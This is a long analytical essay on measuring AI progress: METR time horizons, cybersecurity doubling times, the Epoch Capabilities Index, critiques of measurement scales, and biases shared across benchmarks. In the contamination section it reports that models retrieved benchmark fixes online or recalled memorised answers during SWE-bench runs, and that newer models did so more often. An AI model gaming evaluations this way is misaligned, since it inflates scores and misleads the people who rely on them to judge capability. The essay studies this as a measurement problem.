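Two other groups have since applied METR's method to cybersecurity, using their own tasks and their own figures for how long humans take. One is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In its tasks, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. To keep results comparable over time, it gives each model a simple scaffold and at most 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write) per task.

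AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports a February 2026 estimate that the 80% time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any one model changed this only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But three months earlier, AISI's estimate had been 8 months. Evidently, a doubling time that changes little when any one model is left out can still change a good deal when new models arrive or the analyst fits a different period.

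Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, partly because the test had few tasks left that they could not solve. Only six tasks take experts eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

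The other group, the Australian nonprofit Lyptus Research, got its human times by testing ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the group found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% time horizons of about three hours.

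An earlier study, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), found a similar doubling time, about five months, but a much shorter 50% time horizon of only six minutes for the best models of mid-2025. It used five benchmarks with tasks from half a second to 25 hours. It is not a third independent replication, because Peters went on to form Lyptus Research, as he explains in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*.

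The step from six minutes to three hours is a factor of 30, but the models are only about eight months apart. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, eight months would explain less than a threefold increase, so most of the difference probably comes from the change of method. In *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), Peters lists weaknesses of the first study that could have affected its result: each model had only one attempt per task, the human times relied heavily on AI-assisted estimates, and all the longer tasks came from hacking competitions.

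In METR's own data, the growth rate of time horizons is also less sensitive to assumptions than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the time horizons themselves rose by 28% to 47% when the calculation took failed human attempts into account. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The analysis could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look too short and the growth in time horizons look too slow.

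### Does the ECI predict the time horizon?

The ECI doesn't use the time humans take to complete tasks, so it provides a different kind of check. Ho and colleagues fitted their conversion formula on about 60% of the models that METR had tested, then tested its predictions on the rest. The formula explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks, among the 18 with enough data. Combining benchmarks seems to remove some of the peculiarities of each one.

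Anthropic publishes its own version of the ECI, which adds results from its internal benchmarks. AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* read the values off Anthropic's chart and found that, among models METR had already measured, a straight line explained more than 99% of the variation in the logarithm of the 50% time horizon. For Mythos Preview, the line predicted a 50% time horizon of 40.3 hours, which METR's tasks are too short to confirm or refute.

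By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, a gain of 5 points on the ECI roughly corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. Ho and colleagues' formula gives nearly the same answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on the ECI and 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale. The formula converts 0.84 units into 4.5 doublings, or about 4.5 ECI points per doubling. The ECI is now rising by 14 points a year, so the rule of thumb implies that the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months.

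These high correlations are good evidence that the measures separate old models from new ones, but much weaker evidence that they agree on how two models released in the same month compare. Any two measures on which newer models do better will correlate strongly if the data run from GPT-2 to the models of 2025, just as a child's height and the price of a house may correlate almost perfectly over ten years because both go up.

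### The rates side by side

The table converts METR's days into months and uses Epoch's rule of thumb for the ECI. Time horizons are for a 50% success rate unless marked otherwise.

| Domain | Period | Doubling time | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and research | since 2023 | 4.3 months | METR |
| Software and research | since 2024 | 2.9 months | METR |
| Software and research, 80% | since late 2024 | 4.2 months, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview | AISI, from METR's data |
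| Science questions, mathematics, programming | to mid-2025 | 2 to 6 months | METR |
| Computer use | to March 2025 | similar to the row above | METR |
| Tesla self-driving | to mid-2025 | about 20 months | METR |
| Cybersecurity, 80% | late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity | about 2020 to mid-2025 | about 5 months | Peters |
| Cybersecurity | since 2019 | 9.8 months | Lyptus Research, in The Decoder |
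| Cybersecurity | since 2024 | 5.7 months | Lyptus Research, in The Decoder |
| Many benchmarks (ECI) | since September 2024 | about 4.3 months | Epoch AI, converted |

For work on a computer since about 2024, most estimates of the doubling time are between three and six months. That is close agreement for such different tasks, but the range still produces very different forecasts. Doubling every three months means 16-fold growth a year, while doubling every six months means fourfold growth. After two years, the two forecasts would differ by a factor of 16.

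The figures are also not fully independent. Most use METR's method, two rows reuse the same METR data, and many of the same frontier models appear throughout.

### Do benchmarks rank models in the same order?

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so it does not depend on their scale. Epoch used only benchmarks that had at least five models in common with every other benchmark.

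The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.73. If the scores follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with this correlation put a randomly chosen pair of models in the same order about three times out of four. Benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, had a median correlation of 0.79. For benchmarks of different types, the median was only slightly lower, at 0.68. The ECI correlated more strongly with its component benchmarks, with a median of 0.90, but it is partly made up of their scores.

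Epoch warns that a wide range of release dates also inflates these figures. METR's data include GPT-2, which any test would rank below Claude Opus 4.5. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, which are close enough in ability for benchmarks to disagree about some of them. Rankings are therefore most reliable for models released years apart. Whether a company's new model has overtaken last month's leader can easily depend on the benchmark.

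### One general factor and some smaller ones

If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, a single number can summarise much of the data. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* measured how much, using principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, unrelated to the first, that captures the most of what remains, and so on.

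The first component captured about half the variation. With 20 unrelated benchmarks and plenty of data, each component would capture only about 5%. The benchmarks that contributed most to it all had positive weights of similar size, whether they tested science, programming or mathematics, so it behaves like a measure of general capability. Most models had not been tested on every benchmark, so Epoch estimated the missing scores from the five most similar models. This may have made the data look more orderly than they are.

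The second component was much smaller than the first, and barely larger than what Epoch found in random data. Models with high values on it did well on tasks that require many actions, such as operating a computer, but worse on images and difficult mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness".

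The prediction errors of Ho and colleagues' model fit this picture of Claude and show roughly the opposite pattern for Google's models. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic and Google may have trained their models for different strengths.

A single factor works less well when the scale includes people as well as models. Most people solve nearly all the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI but do little better than guess on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. A single ability score can't account for both patterns, so an extension of the ECI that includes human test-takers uses four abilities: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and older question-answering tests. It predicts scores left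 out of the calculation much better than a version with one ability. In the summer of 2026, it put the best models above every human group in science, about level with skilled non-specialists on long practical tasks, and below experts on puzzles.

The four abilities are still tentative. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and without extra assumptions the calculation gave different answers each time. It produced a consistent set of abilities only after the analysts assumed that experts are at least as good as average people at everything, and that each new version of a model is probably better than the last. Because of the second assumption, this scale cannot provide independent evidence that newer versions are better.

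A strong general factor also doesn't show why models improve at so many things together. Epoch considers two explanations, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" case, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want all of them.

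If the deep explanation is right, a steep trend on existing benchmarks is a reason to expect progress on untested tasks too, whereas if the contingent explanation is right, that progress depends on whether developers pay to train for those tasks. Epoch regards the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's focus on programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for. Scores that followed the general factor would support the deep explanation, but outsiders cannot easily tell which tasks are unusual because they do not know what the models saw in training.

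## Does the exponential come from AI or from the scale?

Benchmarks can rank models in nearly the same order without settling whether progress is linear or exponential. Since late 2024, the best models have improved linearly on Epoch's index and exponentially on METR's chart. The two results are mathematically compatible, but the first suggests steady improvement and the second suggests explosive growth.

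Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that neither chart's vertical axis measures AI capability. He goes beyond the point about exam marks by also offering an explanation of where METR's exponential comes from.

### From tasks solved to hours

Lewis starts by replacing the time horizon with a cruder number, the share of METR's tasks that each model completes. A plot of this share over time looks much like METR's time-horizon chart with a logarithmic axis. The logarithm of the time horizon rises almost in proportion to the share of tasks solved, and Lewis estimates that the time horizon doubles with each gain of about 6 percentage points. Five such gains would therefore appear as a 32-fold increase in the time horizon.

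The 6 points follow roughly from the range of METR's task lengths, which run from about a second to 30 hours. That is a factor of about 100,000, or just under 17 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly, each doubling would contain about 6% of them, so a model whose time horizon doubled could solve about 6% more of the suite. The actual spread is slightly uneven, with somewhat too few short tasks.

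The way METR spaced its tasks did not create the exponential, because the spacing affects the score and not the time horizon. Suppose suite A has six tasks, which take people 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours, and suite B has 32 tasks, which take 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 32 hours. Three successive models complete every task up to 4, 8 and 16 hours respectively, and nothing longer. On suite A they score 50%, 67% and 83%, a steady rise. On suite B they score 12.5%, 25% and 50%, which doubles each time. Their time horizons roughly double at each step on both suites.

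Defenders of the time horizon reply to Lewis that the relationship between models' success and the time tasks take humans is an empirical finding, and he agrees. METR measured the human times separately, and models' success could have been unrelated to them, as it is to the prices of freelance programming jobs. So the growth in hours is real, at least on these tasks. But this doesn't explain why steady progress should multiply the hours, in METR's suite and in several other domains.

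### Why human times multiply

Lewis suggests that the time people need grows exponentially as a task becomes harder for them:

time taken ≈ 10^(difficulty − ability).

A person of ability 0 takes 1 minute, 10 minutes, 100 minutes and about 17 hours to complete tasks of difficulty 0, 1, 2 and 3. Someone whose ability is half a unit higher needs about a third of the time on each. If AI models advanced by one unit of difficulty every year, their time horizon would grow tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months, even though their progress in difficulty was linear. The exponential would then come from how human completion times increase with difficulty, not from anything special about AI.

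Research on human test-takers supports part of this. Completion times are roughly lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. If the median time for a task is one hour and the typical spread is a factor of two, about two thirds of people take between 30 minutes and 2 hours. Psychologists often model the logarithm of the time as difficulty minus ability, so a more able person is faster by the same factor on every task. Lewis sees a similar pattern in METR's data, where different people's times on the same task also vary multiplicatively.

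As an everyday example, he says he can recall the answer to a multiplication much faster than a child can work it out, but would need weeks with the textbooks to answer one question from a doctoral qualifying exam in mathematics. The times differ by orders of magnitude, yet few people would conclude that a doctoral student is thousands of times better at mathematics than he is.

If Lewis is right, a task's length depends on who does it. A "two-hour task" might take a stronger group of contractors one hour and a weaker group four. Timing a different group on the same tasks should multiply all the lengths by about the same factor, which would leave the doubling time unchanged.

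The argument is weakest in its use of "difficulty". Lognormal times for a single task show that differences between people multiply the time taken, but not that time grows exponentially with difficulty across tasks. Showing that would require a separate measure of difficulty with equal intervals, and Lewis himself denies that such a scale exists for capability. If difficulty is instead defined as the logarithm of the time, the relationship is exponential by definition.

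A more independent argument starts from how people build large tasks out of smaller ones. If a task at each level of complexity consists of four tasks from the level below, a 15-minute task leads to tasks of 1, 4 and 16 hours. An AI that moves up the levels at a steady rate therefore makes linear progress measured in levels and exponential progress measured in hours. But someone has to decide what counts as a level. Lewis calls the choice between the two descriptions a matter of interpretative taste, and his argument supports only the conclusion that the data allow, but don't require, a linear description.

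### Time horizon as a measure of capability

Lewis then tests what follows if capability is proportional to the time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, has one of 719 minutes. The 426-minute increase is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so on this assumption a minor version update would be a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. By Lewis's rule, the same update raises the share of tasks solved by only about 8 percentage points.

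He admits the example is favourable. Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend, its estimate is very uncertain, and on the 80% time horizon the step to it is only 40% as large as all previous progress. But the earlier step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 also exceeds all progress before it, on both the 50% and 80% time horizons.

Discounting all the time horizons by the same factor does not change the relative size of the steps. If time horizons on real work are half as long as on METR's tasks, the two models have time horizons of about 147 and 360 minutes, and the step between them is still larger than all the progress before it. Lewis points out that many people treat the usual caveats about reliability or realistic conditions as corrections of this sort. Only a non-linear conversion, such as a logarithm, would change the relative size of the steps.

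However, any quantity that grows exponentially gains as much in one doubling time as in all its previous history. The number of components on a computer chip did so under Moore's Law, and nobody thought it absurd, because the chart showed only the number of components and not how good the chip was. Lewis's example is a strong objection to using hours as a measure of capability, but not to the finding that the hours have doubled.

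Intuition is not a reliable guide to the size of the intervals either. Ho and colleagues report that many people were less impressed by the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than by the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On the paper's capability scale, the three models score 1.01, 1.62 and 2.61, so the later step is about 1.6 times as large as the earlier one. Lewis's figures, which are in hours, make it about 30 times as large. Ho and colleagues suggest that people may have got used to the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or that the estimates for the oldest models are unreliable. The three models are in the same order by impressions, capability scores and hours, but the earlier step is larger only by impressions.

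### Why the ECI does not settle the matter

The distances between models on the ECI depend on the assumed link function, so the index's straight line does not by itself show that progress is linear. Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a clipped linear one, on which the score rises in a straight line from 0% to 100% and is flat on either side. It fit about as well, with an R² (the share of the variation in scores that the fit explains) of 0.868, compared with 0.864 for the logistic curve. Two other measures of fit slightly favoured the logistic curve, so the data do not clearly support either.

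The choice of curve matters because the two curves space the same scores differently. Suppose one model raises the record on a benchmark from 50% to 60%, and a later one raises it from 85% to 95%. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, the first gain is 0.41 units and the second is 1.21, about three times as large. On the clipped linear curve, the two gains are equal. The same scores could therefore look like acceleration on the logistic curve and steady progress on the linear one.

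Changing the curve would probably not alter the ECI's overall trend, because both curves are nearly straight in the middle of the range, where scores are most informative. Lewis expects the choice to affect the gaps between individual models but to leave the broad picture much the same.

He is more worried about the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from its position and slope. On a logistic curve, a rise from 27% to 50% represents the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%, and the ECI applies this to puzzles, programming and mathematics alike. Analysts can drop the assumption by using Mokken scaling, which requires only that more capable models tend to score higher, but this only ranks the models and doesn't show how far apart they are.

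Stricter assumptions would give better intervals. In a Rasch model, all questions have the same discrimination, so one unit of ability adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on every question. Chess ratings work similarly, since a lead of 100 points gives about a 64% chance of winning at any level. But even a perfect Rasch scale for AI would measure only success at answering benchmark questions. A model that beats another in 99.9% of programming contests has odds of winning of about 1,000 to 1, but it isn't necessarily 1,000 times better at programming.

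The ECI's straight line also becomes an exponential when converted to odds. At 14 points a year, on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, a model's log-odds of success rise by 2.9 a year, so its odds multiply by about 19. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, they multiply by about 3. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *General capability* pointed out that taking the logarithm of the time horizon gives a straight line, just as chess ratings turn multiplied odds into equal steps. Lewis replied that this does not show whether capability is proportional to the time horizon or to its logarithm.

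Early thermometers had a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol expand at slightly different rates as they warm, so the size of a degree depended on which liquid a thermometer used until physicists had a theory of temperature. There is no comparable theory for AI capability, and more benchmark scores cannot replace one.

### How small gains in reliability lengthen tasks

A different explanation for the growth in hours starts from how agents fail. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, where the minutes are human working time. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

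S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the agent's half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so the half-life is the same as the 50% time horizon. Ord's reasoning is that longer tasks have more steps and that a mistake at any of them can end the attempt. The steps do not have to be equally long or equally hard.

Suppose each step of a task takes a person one minute and an agent gets 99% of steps right. Its chance of getting through n steps is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 50% after 69 steps, so its time horizon is 69 minutes. Raising its reliability by half a percentage point, to 99.5%, doubles the time horizon to 138 minutes. At 99.9% it would be 693 minutes, close to that of Opus 4.6. A benchmark that tested single steps would show almost no progress, because the score would rise only from 99% to 99.9%.

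This explains why the gains in length are large, but the doubling time is constant only if the failure rate per step halves at regular intervals. If the failure rate instead fell by equal amounts, from 5% to 4%, 3%, 2% and 1%, the time horizon would grow from 14 minutes to 17, 23, 34 and then 69, and the doubling time would keep getting shorter.

Each halving of a small failure rate adds about 0.69 to the log-odds of success, so halving it at a regular rate produces steady progress on a log-odds scale. The ECI's straight line and METR's exponential could therefore come from a single process. But the model does not explain why developers would keep halving the failure rate regularly, so it does not show that the exponential is just an artefact of measuring tasks by how long they take humans.

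Ord's formula only roughly fits real agents. It predicts an 80% time horizon 3.1 times shorter than the 50% one, whereas Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter. The table compares the formula with METR's logistic curve for an agent with a time horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6.

| Length of task | Success, half-life model | Success, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 84% | 77% |
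| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 24 hours | 1.6% | 18% |

Later analyses used a more flexible formula, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that one analysis found a κ of about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. It also reports that Ord has concluded that agents probably do not have a constant failure rate after all.

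The same paper explains why even this conclusion is uncertain. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the other half. It fails on 27% of all attempts in the first hour, then on 20% of those still going in the second hour, 14% in the third and 10% in the fourth. The failure rate seems to fall only because the attempts at the harder tasks end early. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to run an agent repeatedly on the same tasks.

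Controlled experiments support the idea that errors compound. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analysed 10,664 runs on tasks of adjustable length and found that the success rate fell by a roughly constant factor with each equal increase in length. The speed of the decline depended almost as much on the kind of task as on the model. The decline was steepest in a cipher task, where one early wrong edit spoils every later step. An extra minute of human work therefore lowers the chance of success more in some tasks than in others.

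### Can hours measure difficulty?

A more basic objection is that task difficulty cannot be expressed in units of time. Copying an encyclopaedia by hand would take months, but the last page is no harder than the first. A proof may take an afternoon for someone who has the right idea, while someone without it may never finish. Lewis asks what time horizon an average physicist of 1915 would have needed to discover general relativity, and there is no sensible answer. What makes a task hard for an AI model may also differ from what makes it hard for a person, in which case the time a person takes would not measure its difficulty for the model.

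METR's data weaken this objection, because models fail more often on its longer tasks. But human time predicts difficulty well on average and poorly for individual tasks, as GPT-5's uneven results on tasks of similar length showed. Beyond a certain length, it may not predict difficulty at all.

The objection therefore matters most for tasks much longer than those in the suite. METR bases task lengths mostly on successful human attempts, so its scale covers work that people already know how to finish. A time horizon of a month would not show that a model could make a new discovery, even one that would look like a month's work in hindsight.

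### What hours are good for

Defenders of the time horizon can reply that hours need not measure difficulty or intelligence, because employers pay for labour by the hour. An earlier essay, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, criticises ordinary benchmark scores for having no natural units but makes an exception for METR's time horizon because it estimates a real-world quantity. A 20-point jump on FrontierMath, by contrast, may mean only that a model has learned one skill that lets it solve 60 similar problems.

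Lewis thinks that "can do tasks twice as long" is a reasonable first guess at "twice as productive", but he finds the evidence for it weak. The time horizon grew from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026. Over the same period, METR's studies of software engineers went from a 20% loss of productivity with AI to a 20% gain, with many caveats. Doing longer tasks also doesn't necessarily mean doing more work, since an agent that can only manage one-hour tasks can still do eight of them. Being able to do an eight-hour task is worth more only if the work can't be split up or the agent needs less supervision.

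Money would measure economic value more directly, and it has a natural unit and a true zero. But a trend can be unsafe to extrapolate even when the scale is good. According to a comment under Lewis's essay, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of gross world product in about three years if it kept growing at its current rate.

The argument about scales undermines the broad claim that AI capability is growing exponentially, because capability has no agreed scale on which to show it. The argument doesn't affect the claim that AI systems are improving, or the finding that the length of METR tasks that models can complete has grown roughly exponentially. The same objection applies to the claim that progress has sped up. A shorter doubling time means that task length is growing faster, but the speed-up could disappear on a suitably stretched scale of capability. Lewis raises a separate suspicion,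 that the choice of benchmarks produced both the agreement between measures and the acceleration of 2024.

Many forecasts do not need a scale of capability. For example, a forecaster might ask when the time horizon will reach a month of full-time work, or about 170 hours. That is 3.8 doublings from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, which would take 16 months at the recent rate of 4.3 months per doubling, or 27 months at the older rate of seven. On the ECI, at 5 points per doubling, the same distance is 19 points, which also takes about 16 months at 14 points a year. The date stays the same if the forecaster converts the trend to the new scale. Fitting a new straight line to the raw hours would give a later date, so the forecaster still has to judge on which scale progress will stay steady.

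Lewis accepts forecasts of this kind but warns that they only postpone the problem, because someone still has to decide what a given time horizon would mean in practice. AI Futures, a forecasting group, extends the trend in the 80% time horizon to thresholds that he says range from about 3 to 125 years of human work. The highest threshold is about 40 times the lowest, or 5.4 doublings, which would take only about two years at 4.3 months per doubling.

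## Could shared measurement choices produce the agreement?

Averaging many benchmarks reduces only the errors that differ between them. If one test overstates progress and another understates it, the errors partly cancel. An error that all the tests share remains however many tests an analyst adds. If Lewis is right to suspect the choice of benchmarks, that choice could explain both the steep curves and the agreement between them.

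The table lists eight choices that most AI benchmarks share, and how each could distort the apparent level and growth rate of AI capability.

| Shared choice | Error in level | Error in rate |
|---|---|---|
| Developers pick tasks that models fail now but may soon pass | Too low at launch | Too fast soon after launch |
| Programs score the answers | Too high compared with other work | Too fast while training on such tasks grows |
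| Models have seen the answers or can look them up | Too high | Too fast if newer models do it more |
| Every series tests the same few models | None on average | None on average, but all series share the same chance ups and downs |
| Analysts fit only record-setting models | Too high | Too fast if the number of contenders grows |
| Newer models get better scaffolds and larger budgets | Too high for the model alone | Too fast for the model alone |
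| Developers report their own results | Too high | Unclear |
| Some tasks are faulty | Usually too low | Too slow near the ceiling |

### Tests that models are about to pass

A benchmark is most useful if models fail it now and pass it later. One of the main contributors to METR's time-horizon study wrote that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage in one or two years. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, rose from 13.4% at its release in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports the same starting best score, 13.4%, on the hardest part of a newer programming test. Steep rises on single benchmarks therefore partly reflect how developers choose tasks.

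Choosing tasks that models fail can also create a jump in scores without any progress. Suppose a model gets each of 200 candidate tasks right half the time. The benchmark's developer runs it once and keeps the 100 or so tasks that it failed. The model's score on the new benchmark is 0%, but it would score about 50% if it were run again, and so would a successor that is no better.

The time horizon and the ECI are less exposed to this problem than raw scores, because both account for task difficulty. The choice of which kinds of task to include is a bigger problem for them. Developers have little reason to build benchmarks for work where they expect no progress in the next ten years, so fields where AI is improving quickly are probably overrepresented. The trend would then be too fast for work as a whole, though it could still be accurate for those fields. The METR researcher mentions selection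 bias only as a possibility and doesn't estimate its size.

Lewis adds that benchmarks and models develop together, so a change in the tests can hide a change in the models or look like one. Suppose models must gain 28 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on an old benchmark, but only 14 on its successor. If each rise takes a year, the two charts look the same even though the rate of progress has halved. Epoch can detect this by estimating each benchmark's slope in its equation, but only if the assumed curve has the right shape for both benchmarks.

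### Scoring by program

Lee points out that most benchmarks consist of well-defined, self-contained tasks that are easy to check. A program can score them cheaply and in the same way for every model. But developers can also use automatically scored tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. The METR researcher concludes that to avoid overestimating real-world performance, benchmark makers would have to build more realistic tasks than the ones AI companies use for training, which is hard.

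Developers can check whether they have trained on the test itself. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, a paper from October 2026, compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and items with similar meaning. Such a check can find copied or reworded tasks, but it is not meant to find training on the same type of task. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) also counted that kind of training as contamination, even when developers do it openly.

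A model trained on thousands of checkable programming tasks does get better at such tasks, so the improvement is real for that kind of work. It is an artefact if someone uses the curve to measure progress on work that no program can check. Relying on checkable tasks may matter most of the eight choices, because it affects nearly every benchmark at once and its effect grows as developers do more of this training.

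### Leaked and retrieved answers

Contamination in the narrower sense means that a model has seen the test's questions or answers during training. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2023) found that GPT-3 models and several others did better on datasets released before their training data was collected than on later ones, even after allowing for difficulty. On classification tasks that could not have been contaminated, the models rarely did significantly better than a program that always gives the most common answer.

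The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from bug reports that volunteers had already resolved in 12 public software projects. The model gets the report and the old code, and its solution must pass tests it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes using GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the problems, for up to 15 turns each. For some problems, all three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement.

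OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One required a parameter, "edit_only", that the problem never mentioned, and the model's reasoning shows it recalling the parameter from the project's release notes. If memory explained all 31 successes, it would have added 6 percentage points to the score. The inflation from memory tends to grow on a public test, because later models train on more text about the same problems.

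A model with internet access can also look up the answer during the test. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Cursor, a programming-software company, found that in 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful runs, the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. When Cursor blocked access to the internet and the projects' version histories, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, as gmagazine reports.

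The model had retrieved the fix for about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell only 14 points without access, so it could apparently have solved about three quarters of those tasks anyway. That drop is 0.9 in log-odds, about a third of the 2.6 rise in the best score over eight months. The comparison is rough because the models and test conditions differ. But Cursor also found that newer models looked up answers more often than older ones, which would make progress look faster than it was.

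### Which models are on the chart

Almost every series includes the same frontier models from a few companies. If two companies happen to release strong models in the same month, nine benchmarks may all show a jump, but they are nine observations of one event. The jump is real, and using the same models doesn't make the trend too steep or too shallow on average. But having many benchmarks adds little evidence about whether the next few models will continue the trend.

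Fitting the line only to record-setting models creates a bias, because a model is more likely to set a record when the random error in its score is in its favour. The METR researcher puts the usual uncertainty in a time horizon at about a factor of two in each direction. If equally good models had independent errors of this size, the highest estimate would be too high by an average of about 0.3 doublings with two models and 0.8 with ten.

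If the number of equally good contenders grew from two to ten in two years, the record would rise by an extra half-doubling. Real progress at four months per doubling would be six doublings, so the trend would look about 8% too fast. The true effect is probably smaller because all the models take the same tasks, so an unusually easy task helps all of them. But uncertainty has grown as models approach the end of METR's suite. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

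### Scaffolds, budgets and developers' own results

Newer models often have better scaffolds and may use more text to reason. The resulting gain is real if the question is what an AI system can do at any price, but it is an artefact if the question is how much the model itself has improved. The gain can be very large, as the gap between Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

Developers who report their own results can choose the scaffold, the budget and which benchmarks to publish. Wombatech's *SWE-bench Pro* lists three scores that could each be called the best on that test. Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% with Anthropic's own scaffold, GPT-5.4 scored 59.1% with a standard scaffold from Scale AI, which created the benchmark, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47.1% on Scale's private tasks. Because these are three different models, the gaps do not measure how much the developers' choices add to a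 score. But they show that a chart mixing early results from standard tests with later results from developers would be misleading.

Developers' choices would distort the rate only if developers became better at finding favourable conditions, or if a series switched from outside evaluations to developers' reports partway through.

### Faulty tasks

Some benchmark tasks reject correct answers. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, contain errors, so even a model that answers every question correctly can't score much above 93%, as Lee explains. Such faults usually make models look worse than they are and flatten the curve near the top. Analysts can correct for a known error rate, and Lewis notes that Epoch's index allows for ceilings below 100%.

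OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that the problem did not mention, such as a particular function name.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One problem described a single bug, but its tests covered three.
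- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If they were all impossible and the others were sound, the highest score a model could legitimately reach would be about 84%. The record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, so some of the apparent slowdown probably came from the test.

By 1 September 2026, however, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0%, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. It failed only 15 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's figures imply were faulty. The model may have remembered the fixes or guessed what the maintainers had wanted, or some of the problems may have been less broken than the reviewers thought. The faults that held scores down in 2025 may therefore have made progress look too slow that year, then too fast in 2026 by rewarding memory.

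OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. Its automated review, with a final check by a researcher, found 200 of the 731 tasks broken, and a separate panel of engineers found 249. OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30%. Most faults made correct solutions fail, but some tests were so incomplete that wrong solutions could pass. The engineers found such incomplete tests in 9.4% of tasks and the automated review in 4.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post about a separate audit, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable as posed.

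SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro have similar faults because both take tasks from the history of software projects. Developers wrote each project's tests to check one particular change, and many of these tests reject other valid solutions. Agreement between the two benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between benchmarks with different designs.

### Correlated scores and correlated errors

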